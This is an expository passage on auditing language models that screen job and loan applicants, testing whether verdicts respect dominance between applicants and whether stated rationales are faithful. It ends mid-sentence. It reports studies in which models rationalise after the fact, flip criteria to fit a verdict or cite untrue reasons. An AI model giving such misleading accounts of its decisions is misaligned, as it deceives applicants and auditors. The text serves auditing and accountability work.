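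When two rationales name different criteria, the auditor should compare the applicants on every criterion named in either. Ana's rationale names experience and work sample, and Ben's names only references. Comparing them on references alone would be unfair to the employer, since Ana's other strengths might have made up for her average references. Using only the criteria that both rationales name would leave none, and every applicant would then trivially dominate every other. Ana and Ben have the same ratings, 4, 4 and 3, on the three combined criteria. Equal profiles dominate each other, so the different verdicts are a violation even without counting Ben's better degree.

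If the model cites different criteria each time it explains the same verdict, the auditor can combine the lists from several runs. This gives the employer the benefit of the doubt but leaves fewer usable pairs.

Castleman and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the criteria from the job description before any model judges a candidate. They used language models to sort 186 job descriptions into required and preferred qualifications, then generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had and more. They checked a sample of 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that changed only in the résumé's summary.

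### Fixing the directions first

The auditor should decide which way each criterion counts before looking at any verdicts, because a model can count the same feature for or against a candidate to fit its verdict. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 14 models which of two passages better matched a literary style, and to explain their choices. Each model judged the same passages twice, once with correct labels showing which was by a human and which by an AI, and once with the labels swapped. One passage imitated a Cockney accent with heavy phonetic spelling. When it was correctly labelled as human, models praised the spelling as commitment to the accent, but when it was labelled as AI, they called it "caricatured" and "nearly incomprehensible".

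When paired explanations discussed whether a passage obeyed the style's formal rules, the argument switched to supporting the other passage 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. An auditor who used the rationales to decide which passage each criterion favored would therefore let the verdict influence that decision, and would miss some violations.

Some criteria have no obvious direction, like the daily rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Even experience can be disputed. Having more experience than the client required added only 0.07 points to a freelancer's score on the ten-point scale in that experiment, so an employer might reasonably argue that the criterion was "enough experience". If the two sides can't agree on a direction, the auditor can compare only applicants who are equal on that criterion. The two sides also need to agree on which reasons for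 preferring the weaker applicant are legitimate before anyone sees the verdicts.

### Who grades the strengths?

Until now, Ana's and Ben's ratings have been undisputed. In practice, someone has to read two work samples and decide that both deserve a 4.

If the tested model itself rates Ben at least as high as Ana on every criterion and then rejects him, the employer can't complain that an outsider misread the files. But the model should grade each file in a fresh session that doesn't include the verdict. In Haverals and Martin's study, when a model changed its choice after the labels were swapped, it also reversed its judgment on at least one criterion in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when its choice stayed the same. Grades given after a verdict may likewise just repeat it.

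A model other than the one that made the decision can grade the files. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick assessed job proposals on nine criteria, one proposal at a time, with its memory cleared in between. On a small sample, its scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. The researchers had deliberately chosen criteria that are easy to check, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job post, so the result is less reassuring for qualities like leadership. For those, two people who don't know the verdicts are a better choice, and the auditor can drop any pair of candidates if the two graders disagree about who is stronger.

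The grader must distinguish unfavorable information from missing information. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a method for clinical notes in which a language model marks each fact as present, explicitly absent or unknown, and supports it with an exact quotation. Ordinary code then works out which risk scores are still possible. The same idea suits applications. If Ana's file gives no employment dates, she may have a longer gap than Ben, so the auditor shouldn't record her gap as zero. A cautious auditor would say that one applicant dominates another only if that holds whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

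### When grades are too coarse

Suppose the employer originally marked the work samples out of 100, and a grade of 4 covers marks from 61 to 80. Ana scored 78 and Ben scored 63, so both get a 4, and Ben appears to dominate Ana because he has the better degree. On the original marks, Ana has the better sample, so neither dominates the other, and choosing her looks like a dominance violation only because the grades are coarse.

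Rounding marks into bands can add false dominated pairs, but it never hides a real one, because it can't reverse the order when one applicant is truly at least as strong on everything. Each tie in the ratings might hide a real difference, and Ben and Ana tie on three of their four ratings.

The auditor can reduce the risk by checking the underlying evidence wherever two applicants tie. Ben's dominance holds if the facts are identical, for instance if both have exactly four years' experience, or if he is at least as good on the original marks. Where there are no finer marks, the auditor can require a lead of two points. If any grade might be wrong by one point in either direction, that lead guarantees that the applicant is at least as strong on that criterion. This rule would exclude Ben, who never leads by more than one point. The problem doesn't arise if the model itself received only the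 grades, because then its input contained nothing about either sample except a 4.

### "Not the right fit"

Finer grades don't help when the stated reason for rejecting Ben is that he was "not the right fit", because nobody can look up his rating for fit. If the employer decides after the verdict that Ana fits and Ben doesn't, he no longer dominates her, and the violation disappears. If the employer gives every accepted applicant in any pool a 1 for fit and every rejected one a 0, no rejected applicant can dominate an accepted one, so some monotone rule will reproduce the verdicts, whatever they are.

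Other phrases, such as "overall impression" or "a stronger application", have the same effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) has a category for evasive explanations that give no specific reason, with the example "My selection reflects multiple factors and preferences." An auditor can't catch a contradiction in a sentence like that because it names nothing to compare.

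To make "fit" testable, the auditor has to get the employer to say, before the verdicts, what in the file would show it. "Has worked in a team of fewer than ten people" is a criterion a stranger could grade. If the employer can't supply such a criterion, the auditor should record the rationale as untestable, not as consistent. The whole-file test may still be possible, since it doesn't depend on the rationale's wording. Whatever "fit" means, the model had to judge it from the file, so an applicant who is at least as strong on every relevant fact there should fit at least as well.

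## When may a stronger applicant properly be rejected?

Suppose Ben matches or beats Ana on every relevant fact in their files, but the model accepts Ana and rejects Ben. The proof that no weighing of those facts can produce these verdicts assumes that a better rating never counts against an applicant, and that both applicants faced the same rule and cutoff. An employer can deny either assumption and will sometimes be right. Each denial is a factual claim that an auditor can check. A true denial defends the verdict, but the model's rationale is faithful only if it contains the same reason.

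### When more is not better

An employer may not want the most accomplished applicant. *Too Good to Hire?* (Galperin, Hahl, Sterling and Guo, *Administrative Science Quarterly*, 2020) reports four experiments in which people with hiring experience assessed invented candidates. In the mock LinkedIn pages described in HRM's *Overqualified candidates*, two candidates had the same job function, but one had led a team of ten and supported deals worth $1.5 billion, while the other had led two people and supported deals worth $15 million. Participants were less likely to choose the more accomplished candidate. They doubted that someone so capable would care about the organisation's mission, and they expected that person to leave early.

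If the doubt is about commitment, evidence of commitment should remove it. In some versions, the researchers therefore added that a candidate was motivated, believed in the mission or had turned down other offers. According to Greve (2019), in *Hire the Second Best! When the Expert Looks Suspicious*, any such signal made the extremely capable candidate more likely to be hired than the less capable one. HRM, however, reports that the reassurance helped less than one would expect and that the bias persisted. The worry about commitment therefore explains the whole penalty on Greve's account, but only part of it on HRM's.

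An auditor can run the same test on a language model by adding a line about commitment to the stronger applicant's file. If the model no longer rejects the applicant, doubt about commitment, the reason employers give, probably explains the original rejection. If the model still rejects the applicant, it may have given the line little weight, because commitment is easy to claim and hard to check, as Galperin says in Delve's *Why Employers Think Overqualified Job Applicants Lack Commitment, with Roman Galperin*. A reference from someone who can vouch for the applicant's interest would make a better test.

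The worry has some basis. In *Study Shows Hiring Managers View Overqualified Job Seekers as Lacking Commitment* (Wiker, 2019), Hahl says that turnover is somewhat higher among employees who feel overqualified, and that managers will be right about some applicants and wrong about others. He also says that applicants can improve their chances somewhat by leaving qualifications out. Human hiring therefore has monotonicity violations too.

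Some employers openly set an upper limit on test scores. The police in New London, Connecticut, interviewed only candidates who scored from 20 to 27 on a test, according to ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops*, because they feared that higher scorers would get bored and leave after costly training. Robert Jordan, a rejected applicant, sued the city, and in 2000 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy. Jordan had some evidence that high scorers are no more dissatisfied with the job, but the court held that the city needed only a rational basis for its belief, which the test maker's guidance provided. A rejection letter would have been faithful if it told Jordan that his score was above the range, but not if it praised his score and blamed something else.

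A fixed upper limit is easy to check, because nobody above it should get in. If Ben's employer claimed that a degree grade above 3 disqualified him, Chloe's acceptance with a 5 would refute the claim. The employer could instead say that a grade above 3 counts against an applicant without disqualifying them. Chloe's acceptance doesn't refute that, but only because her references are a 4 and Ben's are a 3, so they might have made up for her degree. If her references had also been a 3, Ben would have matched or beaten her on everything, even with high grades counted as a drawback.

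Lenders write such exceptions into their rules before they judge anyone. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes two credit scorecards based on data about 150,000 borrowers. Every factor has a fixed direction and a reason for it. More open loans mean more risk, for example, but zero loans is exempt from this rule because someone who has never borrowed has little or no repayment history. Poretschkin calls this exemption common practice. It covers only zero, so a lender may prefer an applicant with one loan to one with none, all else being equal, but not an applicant with three loans to one with two. Late payments have no such exemption, and a borrower with none gets the most points.

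An applicant who leaves an entry blank can also score higher than one who fills it in. On the researchers' hand-built scorecard, an applicant who left monthly income blank got 2 points, while one who reported 6,000 got 0. The data supported this, since 5.5% of past borrowers with a blank income had defaulted, compared with 6.4% of those who reported about 6,000. An auditor should therefore leave out any pair in which only one applicant reported an income.

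Very high income is a harder case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that exceptionally high earnings may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, which can properly lower an applicant's chance of repaying. The auditor can test for this by changing the high earner's application to show a permanent job and ten years of steady pay. If the model still penalizes the high income, volatility didn't explain the penalty.

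Language models sometimes treat seniority as a drawback too, though not consistently. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They collected hundreds of samples of reasoning for each résumé and restarted the model from every sentence to measure how each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 percentage points for one résumé, and a remark that another applicant was a chief technology officer lowered it by 3.4. But "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by about one percentage point for each of four résumés. The researchers didn't edit anyone's seniority, so the results don't show whether a more junior applicant would have done better. Still, an employer has reason to check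 whether its model marks down overqualified people before claiming that it does.

Whether a stronger record should help or hurt an applicant may also depend on what the decision is for. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose one recipient from four people ranging from an undergraduate to a tenured professor. The GPT model almost always picked the PhD candidate, which is sensible if the decision should favour need over rank. In one scenario, Gemma chose the professor under three orderings of the options and the PhD candidate under the other two, so neither need nor rank can explain its choices.

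An employer may have a good defence for rejecting an overqualified applicant. But if the model rejected the applicant for being too senior, its rationale is faithful only if it counts seniority against them. A rationale that lists seniority as a strength misreports how the model used it, and one that doesn't mention seniority leaves out the deciding reason.

### When a strength changes the meaning of another fact

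A portfolio of three projects looks respectable for a junior designer but thin for a head of design. An employer might therefore accept a junior designer and reject a head of design with the same portfolio, even though the head of design has the better title.

Suppose the employer rates each applicant's title and portfolio from 1 to 5, adds the two ratings, and subtracts two points for every point by which the title's rating exceeds the portfolio's.

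| | Thin portfolio (2) | Full portfolio (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior title (1) | 3 | 6 |
| Senior title (5) | 1 | 10 |

An employer's scoring rule subtracts two points for a senior title if the applicant's portfolio is thin and adds four if it is full. This rule doesn't always reward a better title, but it is reasonable and the employer could explain it to anyone.

To test the excuse, the auditor needs verdicts on four versions of the same application, with a thin and a full portfolio, each with and without the senior title. The excuse holds if the senior title lowers the verdict only when the portfolio is thin. If the title also hurts an applicant with a full portfolio, the model is treating seniority itself as a drawback, and the employer needs the overqualification defence. If the title hurts neither applicant, something else caused the rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that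 people should have "what-if" access to models that judge them, meaning the right to try a limited set of alternative inputs, and four versions of one application would be a modest request.

Rejecting the stronger applicant is defensible if a more senior title raises the standard for the portfolio. The rationale is then faithful if it says so, for instance by calling three projects too few for someone at that level. "Impressive seniority, but a thin portfolio" is unfaithful because it counts the title as a strength, even though the portfolio was inadequate only because of the title.

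Sometimes the other fact is one the employer should not use, such as gender. Hahl told Wiker that managers may doubt the commitment of women of child-rearing age, and that being overqualified can help these women by countering that doubt. The same record would then count against a man and in favour of a woman. A rationale that included this reason would be faithful, but the verdict would still be indefensible. The auditor can test for this by changing the applicant's gender at both levels of qualification.

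### Choosing people for a team

Team fit justifies choosing Ana over Ben, a stronger applicant, less often than it seems to. If the employer measures a team's value in a way that a better member never lowers, replacing Ana with Ben can't make the team worse. A concern for balance can then make the two applicants equal, but it can't put Ana ahead.

An employer may be justified in rejecting a stronger applicant if the weaker one would make an equally good team. Suppose it has two places and scores a team by adding the best rating that any member has on each criterion. Ana and Chloe together have 4 for experience, 5 for the degree, 4 for the work sample and 4 for references, a total of 17. Ben has a better degree than Ana, but he and Chloe also total 17 because Chloe already has a 5 for hers. The employer could then choose Ana over Ben by any fair means without getting a worse team.

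But the rule also affects the other applicants. Dev and Chloe would make a team worth 18, so an employer who uses the rule to justify rejecting Ben must explain why Dev didn't get a place. A minimum of 3 for the degree would explain this. The auditor can calculate the worth of every possible team to check whether the employer's choice was among the best.

If the employer insists that Ana was better for the team, she may have offered something missing from the comparison, such as a language that nobody else speaks. That is an unstated criterion, and the whole-file test would have included it. Alternatively, the team could have too many strong people. Recruiting News Network describes research on basketball and soccer teams whose results began to decline once elite players outnumbered the others by more than about two to one. This is a trade site's summary of a finding about sport, so the employer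 would need better evidence that it applies to an office, and would also need to show that its team was near that point when it rejected Ben.

In a search that goes on for months, the team changes between decisions. If Ana joined in March, the team may not need Ben in April if his skills are similar, even if he would have been the better choice in March. The auditor can test this explanation by giving the model both files with the same description of the existing team. If the model originally received no such description, changes in the team can't explain its decisions.

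A genuine reason about the team can justify rejecting a stronger applicant. But if Ben was rejected because the team already had someone with his strengths, and his letter instead called his references "merely adequate", the stated rationale is still unfaithful.

### When places run out or the standard changes

A model that reads one application at a time normally isn't told how many places are left. If Ben missed out because the last place had gone, the recruiter or the software around the model probably made that decision. The model's verdict on him should then be an acceptance, or a score at least as high as Ana's. If the log shows that the model rejected him, the shortage of places didn't cause the rejection. If the log shows an acceptance, the final decision is defensible, but a letter that criticised his references gave a reason that didn't affect the decision.

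A stronger applicant may properly be rejected if the standard rose between the two decisions. Suppose the cutoff rose from 70 to 80 on 1 March. Ana could have been admitted with 75 in February, and Ben, the stronger applicant, rejected with 78 in March. If Ben had scored 73, the new cutoff would explain his rejection but not why he scored lower than Ana. If a single rise explains the conflicts, the weaker applicant in every conflicting pair must have been admitted before it and the stronger one rejected after it, so conflicting verdicts from the same month need another explanation.

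This check needs scores, and a model that only answers yes or no may have no cutoff. Roy and colleagues had to search for the cutoff that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions. Where no cutoff exists, the employer must show that something else changed, such as the instructions, the job description or the version of the model. The auditor can then resubmit Ana's application under the later conditions. If the model now consistently rejects her as well, the standard changed. If it still accepts her, a changed standard does not explain why the model rejected the stronger applicant.

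An employer that deliberately raised its standard can defend both verdicts. If the supplier updated the model and nobody noticed, the update explains the difference without justifying it. In either case, Ben's rationale can be faithful if it is based on the standard that applied to him, but not if it presents that standard as unchanged.

### Lotteries and quotas

Some organisations set a minimum and choose by lot among everyone who passes it. A stronger applicant can then lose to a weaker one without injustice, if the organisation announced the lottery and ran it properly. The best evidence that it ran the lottery properly is a record of the draw. If the employer claims that the model chose at random, the auditor can have the model repeat the choice many times. In a fair draw between two people, Ben should win about half the time, and his chance of losing 20 draws in a row is about one in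 a million.

Language models are poor substitutes for a lottery. Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates of different races and genders. A fair lottery would pick each group equally often, but several models didn't, and they picked White men least often. When models were free to abstain but chose a candidate anyway, their explanations sometimes cited an untrue advantage, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted similarly. If chance decides between qualified applicants, any rationale that cites merit as the reason for the choice is unfaithful, and an accurate one would be that the rejected applicant met the standard but lost the draw.

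A quota reserves some places for a particular group. Suppose the employer has ten places and must give at least four to local residents, and Ben, who lives elsewhere, loses to a weaker resident. The quota could explain this if exactly four residents got in. If six did, the employer could have given Ben the weaker resident's place and still met the quota, so the quota doesn't explain his rejection. A quota also can't justify accepting a weaker applicant over a stronger one from the same group, so the auditor should run the dominance test separately within each group.

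A quota justifies rejecting a stronger applicant only if the law allows it. Legality doesn't affect whether the model's rationale is faithful, which depends only on whether the rationale mentions the quota when the quota decided the outcome.

### Setting the terms in advance

A tester who builds the cases can remove most of these excuses in advance. In the résumé pairs that Castleman and colleagues generated, the stronger candidate's extra qualifications all come from the employer's own job description, so the employer can hardly call them a sign of overqualification. The model compares two candidates at a time and has no existing team to consider. The researchers acknowledge that real hiring is more complicated than this idealised scenario.

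For a test with Ana's and Ben's files, the instructions could include these terms:

- A higher rating on any of the four criteria never counts against an applicant, whatever the other ratings are.
- Judge each applicant alone, by the same standard.
- There is a place for everyone who meets the standard, with no quota and no draw.

The tester should also use the same version of the model for both files and vary the qualifications only within the range the job calls for. If the advertisement asks for three to five years of experience, comparing three years with four is safer than comparing four with twenty. Both files should contain the same statement about why the applicant wants the job.

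The applicants should also be identical in facts that the job description doesn't mention, since we can't predict whether those facts will help or hurt. Knowing Spanish helped applicants in Arcuschin and colleagues' study, but in Macar and colleagues' experiment, the chance of an interview fell by 5.9 points when Qwen3-8B's output mentioned that an applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish.

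Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each job. In their test for a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score over 20 runs rose, as expected, from 72.0 to 81.2 when they added three preferred qualifications and fell to 59.5 when they removed three required ones. They also found that a model may change a score without changing its shortlist recommendation, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to count a lower score as a violation or only a worse recommendation.

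Once the verdicts exist, it's too late to change the instructions. But before anyone compares the verdicts, the auditor can still ask the employer to write down every upper limit, exemption, quota and lottery, the number of places, and the date of each change in the standard. That way the employer can't later invent an exception to fit Ben. If the list includes an upper limit, the auditor should compare only applicants below it.

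## How often does a real applicant pool contain a dominated pair?

Ben could challenge his rejection because he matched or beat Ana, who was accepted, on every criterion. Most rejected applicants won't find an accepted applicant they matched or beat on everything. As the number of criteria grows, it becomes more likely that each of two applicants is better than the other on at least one, so that neither dominates.

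Suppose an employer rates applicants on d criteria, no two applicants tie on any criterion, and ratings on different criteria are independent. If we pick two applicants at random, the first has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any one criterion and a (1/2)^d chance of being ahead on all d. The second has the same chance of being ahead on all d, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

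A pool of 200 applicants contains 19,900 pairs. With five criteria, we can expect one pair in 16 to be dominated, or about 1,244 pairs. With ten criteria, it is one in 512, or about 39 pairs, and with 15 criteria, only about one pair in the whole pool. Larger pools contain many more dominated pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants. With ten criteria, a pool of 2,000 would contain about 3,900.

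An auditor can use any of these pairs, but a rejected applicant can use only those in which they dominate someone the model accepted. Suppose there are ten criteria and the model accepted 20 people who are no stronger than the rest of the pool. A typical rejected applicant then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating each of them, and about a 2% chance of dominating at least one. If the accepted people are stronger than average, both chances are lower.

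We can also count the applicants whom nobody dominates. If we rank all 200 applicants on one criterion, only someone ranked higher who also wins on every other criterion can dominate a given applicant. With two criteria, the applicant ranked k therefore has a 1/k chance of being undominated, and the expected number of undominated applicants is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200, or about six. Repeating the argument for each further criterion gives about 67 undominated applicants for five criteria and about 180 for ten.

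*On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) showed that, for a fixed number of criteria d, the average number of undominated applicants grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the pool size n, (ln n)^(d−1). In a large enough pool, almost every applicant is therefore worse than some other applicant on every criterion. But with ten criteria, 200 applicants are far too few for this to happen, and 180 of them are undominated. An employer could fill 20 places at random from those 180, and no rejected applicant would dominate an accepted one.

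### What changes the count

Coarse grades create more dominated pairs because they create ties. If each criterion has k equally likely grades, the chance that one applicant at least matches another on a given criterion is (k+1)/2k. Across d criteria, the share of dominated pairs is then 2 × ((k+1)/2k)^d − (1/k)^d. The last term avoids double-counting pairs with identical grades, in which each applicant dominates the other. With three grades and ten criteria, the share is about 3.5%, or roughly 690 pairs.

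However, if each grade covers a third of a finer scale, only about 39 of those 690 pairs would still be dominated pairs on that scale.

Positive correlation between criteria also raises the number of dominated pairs. Able people may do well both in their degree and on a work sample, for example. Suppose each rating is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill for that criterion, all independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Any two criteria then have a correlation of 0.5. Applicant A beats applicant B on all d criteria if A's shortfall in general ability, which is negative if A has more of it, is smaller than A's lead in every separate skill. The shortfall and the d leads are d + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the shortfall is the smallest with probability 1/(d+1). Either applicant might be the stronger one, so the share of dominated pairs is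 2/(d+1).

The table gives the expected number of dominated pairs among 200 applicants.

| Criteria | Independent, no ties | Independent, three grades | Correlation of 0.5, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,244 | 5,159 | 6,633 |
| 10 | 39 | 690 | 3,618 |
| 15 | 1 | 91 | 2,488 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between any two of the ten criteria raises the number of dominated pairs from 39 to about 730, according to a numerical calculation.

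Trade-offs between criteria make dominated pairs rarer. If two of the ten criteria have a correlation of −0.5 and the rest are independent, the number of dominated pairs falls from 39 to 26. If two criteria trade off exactly, as years of study and years of work might among people of the same age, there are no dominated pairs unless applicants tie on those two criteria. Shortlisting can also create trade-offs, because if only people with a high total reach the model, anyone weak on one criterion must be strong on another.

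The formulas can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a real pool. An auditor who has the ratings should count the dominated pairs instead, which takes a computer very little time.

### How much does finding no violation prove?

A dominated pair can be a violation only if the model accepts one applicant and rejects the other. If the model accepts 20 of 200 applicants, 3,600 of the 19,900 pairs have different verdicts, or 18%. If the verdicts were unrelated to the ratings, about seven of the 39 dominated pairs would have different verdicts, and we would expect three or four of those to be violations. If the model gives scores, the auditor can use every dominated pair in which the scores differ.

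"We found no violations" therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how many pairs could have shown one. If the true violation rate among informative pairs is v, and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in m pairs is (1 − v)^m. This chance is at least 5% for any rate up to 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is close to 3/m when m is large. Seven pairs without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 35%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. If one of the seven pairs is a violation, a similar calculation gives an upper limit of 52%.

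These limits are too optimistic if the same applicant appears in several pairs, because one odd verdict can then affect all of them. Using only pairs that share no applicants, chosen without looking at which member the model accepted, avoids this problem. Each informative pair contains one accepted applicant, so 20 acceptances give at most 20 such pairs, and the upper limit can't fall below 14%. A report on the pool with ten criteria might read: "Of 39 dominated pairs, seven had different verdicts. These seven shared no applicants and included no violations, so the violation rate among such pairs could be as high as 35%."

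### What real sets of cases show

Researchers in AI and law have looked for dominance violations in large sets of existing cases. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) examined COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. They used data published by the news outlet ProPublica on some 11,000 people whom COMPAS assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They again measured consistency, the percentage of cases not involved in any violation.

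They first compared the risk scores with five facts about each defendant: age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, number of previous offences, and whether the person had a partner. Consistency was between 0% and 14%, depending on the score, its format and the method used to set the directions, and never exceeded 1% for the raw scores. This was surprising because COMPAS's developers describe the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which can't violate dominance if the directions are right.

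The researchers concluded that the data probably lacked some of the program's inputs, such as the defendant's history of violence or drug problems. Like Ben's employment gap, such a missing fact could explain an apparent violation.

In 2025, van Woerkom and colleagues proved that decisions by any generalized linear model, which puts a weighted sum through a function that only rises or only falls, are 100% consistent. They also repeated the test with inputs that mostly described criminal history, and all three raw scores were 0% consistent. They still consider missing inputs the most likely cause, although COMPAS might instead use some facts, such as age, nonlinearly. An auditor who leaves out many of a model's inputs can therefore find violations almost everywhere, even if the model follows a monotone rule.

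The second COMPAS test had a much better list of inputs. The program recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores, which were in the data. Across about 12,000 recommendations, van Woerkom and colleagues found 84% consistency using the raw risk scores and 100% using the same scores converted to a ten-point scale.

That rise should have been impossible, because coarser grades never hide a dominated pair. The researchers' third finding, that the conversion was faulty, explains it. One defendant's raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending became a 7, while another's lower score of 0.11 became an 8. In their 2024 paper, the researchers considered several causes, including the use of different reference groups for different defendants, which they thought unlikely. The 2025 work concludes that COMPAS did use several reference groups, so a 7 from one group may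 not be comparable with a 7 from another. An employer that grades applicants separately in each office could cause the same problem, so the auditor should ask about this before comparing grades.

A few unusual cases can also cause most of the inconsistency. In a separate analysis of 5,873 cases from the same data, van Woerkom and colleagues used whether the defendant actually reoffended as the outcome, and found that only 8.1% of the cases were consistent. Of the 5,400 inconsistent cases, 4,061 conflict with one of two exceptions: a man of 23 with 11 previous offences who didn't reoffend, and a woman of 49 with none who did. Such exceptions are to be expected, because no rule determines who will reoffend. When the researchers replaced the outcomes in a simplified version of the data with the predictions of a sensible rule, all 907 cases were consistent.

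High consistency can be misleading too. The same researchers tested data on 7,010 fictional customers of a phone company, some of whom had cancelled their contracts. Consistency was 95.6%, but for 6,009 customers, no other customer with the same outcome forced that outcome by dominance, which suggests that few customers were comparable. A different statistical method for setting the directions reduced that number to 1,259, and consistency fell to 59.2%. The researchers take the higher consistency as a sign that the first method sets the directions better, but that method may just have left fewer pairs that could conflict.

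### The objection that there are too many factors

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, object to Horty's result model because they consider it unrealistic to expect enough precedents to give much guidance. A court need not follow a precedent if the new case has one fewer factor for the side that won, or one more for the side that lost. Researchers often describe American trade-secrets cases by 26 factors, 13 for each side, which allows 67,108,864 combinations.

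The objection is right about most individual cases, but an auditor who has a whole set of cases can look for dominated pairs among all of them. If each of the 26 factors is present half the time, independently of the rest, the formula for grades (with k = 2) gives about 22 dominated pairs among 200 cases. Those pairs would include at most about 45 of the cases. Ben would probably have no dominance argument if his employer used 26 yes-or-no criteria, but an auditor might still find a violation somewhere in the pool.

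Bench-Capon and Atkinson's remedy is to group the factors by legal issue and compare cases one issue at a time. They illustrate it with a lawsuit against the Jack Daniel distillery over a secret recipe. The court had to decide whether the recipe was valuable even though others could work it out, and whether the distillery had a duty of confidence even though the plaintiff had revealed the recipe in negotiations. One precedent settles the issue of value for the plaintiff, and another settles the issue of confidence. Together they decide the case if the court compares issue by issue, but neither would bind a court that compared whole cases, because each precedent lacks one of the new case's difficulties.

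Each issue involves only five to seven factors. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that a program organised by issue could make a prediction in 99.5% of cases, while one that compared whole cases could do so in 73.1%. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) divides the issues further, so that each step involves at most five considerations, which can combine in 32 ways. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every step, even under the result model.

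### Getting more comparisons in a hiring pool

An auditor could apply the same idea to hiring by having the model score groups of criteria before it gives a verdict. With 200 applicants and 12 independent, finely graded criteria, comparing applicants on all 12 at once gives only about ten dominated pairs. If the model first scores three groups of four criteria, such as skills, record and references, each group gives about 2,490 dominated pairs. The auditor can check whether the model ever gives the dominated applicant the higher group score. If the group scores are also independent, about 4,975 pairs are dominated on those three scores, and the auditor can check the final verdict against them. The COMPAS test of supervision levels was a check of this last kind.

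Either the model must score the groups, or the auditor and the employer must agree on the scores. If the auditor adds up the criteria in each group, the employer can reject the equal weights this assumes. Unless the instructions forbid it, the model might also let one criterion affect the verdict directly as well as through its group. The verdict could then conflict with the group scores even if the model's stated reasons were faithful.

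Grouping can also change which cases conflict. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon discusses Canavotto and Horty's result that grouping factors can let precedents settle a case they would otherwise leave open, or leave open a case they would otherwise settle. He concludes that intermediate groupings should help explain a decision but shouldn't determine which outcomes are allowed. The auditor should therefore fix the groups before seeing any verdicts, and report whether each conflict remains when the applicants are compared on the original criteria.

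A simpler remedy is to use fewer criteria. Cutting the list from ten to five raises the expected number of dominated pairs from 39 to 1,244. If those five are the stated criteria, comparing the pairs is the stated-criteria test, so a violation is evidence against the rationales but not necessarily against the verdicts.

The auditor can also keep all ten criteria and accept near-dominance, in which the dominant applicant may trail by a small stated margin on each criterion. If marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a five-point margin raises the number of pairs from 39 to about 99, and a ten-point margin raises it to about 221.

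If one applicant only nearly dominates another, a monotone rule can still explain why the stronger one was rejected. Suppose a rejected applicant leads an accepted one by 20 points on nine criteria and trails by three on references. A weighted sum could favour the accepted applicant, but only if references counted for more than 60 times as much as the average of the other criteria. A minimum reference score that fell between the two applicants' scores would also explain the result. The employer may be unwilling to defend either rule, especially if it has already described how much references matter. Near-dominance is therefore useful for questioning an employer, but it doesn't prove a contradiction by itself.

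An auditor who can run the model can make a dominated pair by copying Ana's file and improving one strength. The copy dominates the original however many criteria there are, so the auditor doesn't need to search the pool for rare pairs.

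## How can one cited strength be improved without changing anything else?

To test for a monotonicity violation, an auditor improves one strength in a copy of an application and compares the model's verdicts on the two versions. The test has six steps:

1. Submit the application and save the verdict, the rationale and any score.
2. Pick a strength that the rationale cites, and check that the file really contains it.
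3. Write down which direction is better and which results would count as a violation.
4. Make a copy of the file and improve that strength everywhere the file mentions it.
5. Submit the copy in a fresh session, with the same instructions and the same version of the model.
6. Compare the two results.

The check in step 2 is necessary because models misdescribe what they have read. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models answer trivia questions by choosing between candidates, such as films, each with a short profile. The models also had to name something missing from the profile of a candidate they had ruled out. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

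### One more year of experience

Kim applies for a payroll job that asks for three to five years of relevant experience. The model gives her 74 points out of 100, accepts her because the pass mark is 70, and cites her "three years of solid payroll work" as a strength. The auditor makes a copy of her application that lists four years of payroll work instead of three.

| Part of the file | Original | Edited copy |
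|---|---|---|
| Summary | Payroll analyst with three years' experience | Payroll analyst with four years' experience |
| Norwood Foods, payroll analyst | September 2023 to September 2026 | September 2022 to September 2026 |
| Bell's Hardware, shop assistant | September 2021 to September 2023 | September 2021 to September 2022 |
| Everything else | Unchanged | Unchanged |

To give Kim an extra year of payroll experience, the auditor replaces a year of her shop work with a year of payroll work. This is harmless if both sides agree that shop work doesn't count for this job. Changing only the start date at Norwood Foods would make Kim appear to have held two full-time jobs at once, and moving her graduation back a year would probably make her look older.

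If the copy scores 79, the verdict has improved, and if it scores 74 again, the verdict is unchanged. If it scores 66, the model now rejects Kim, even though the only difference is an extra year of the experience it cited as a strength.

### A higher income

Leo applies for a loan. The model approves $10,000 and cites his "stable income". His application contains this line:

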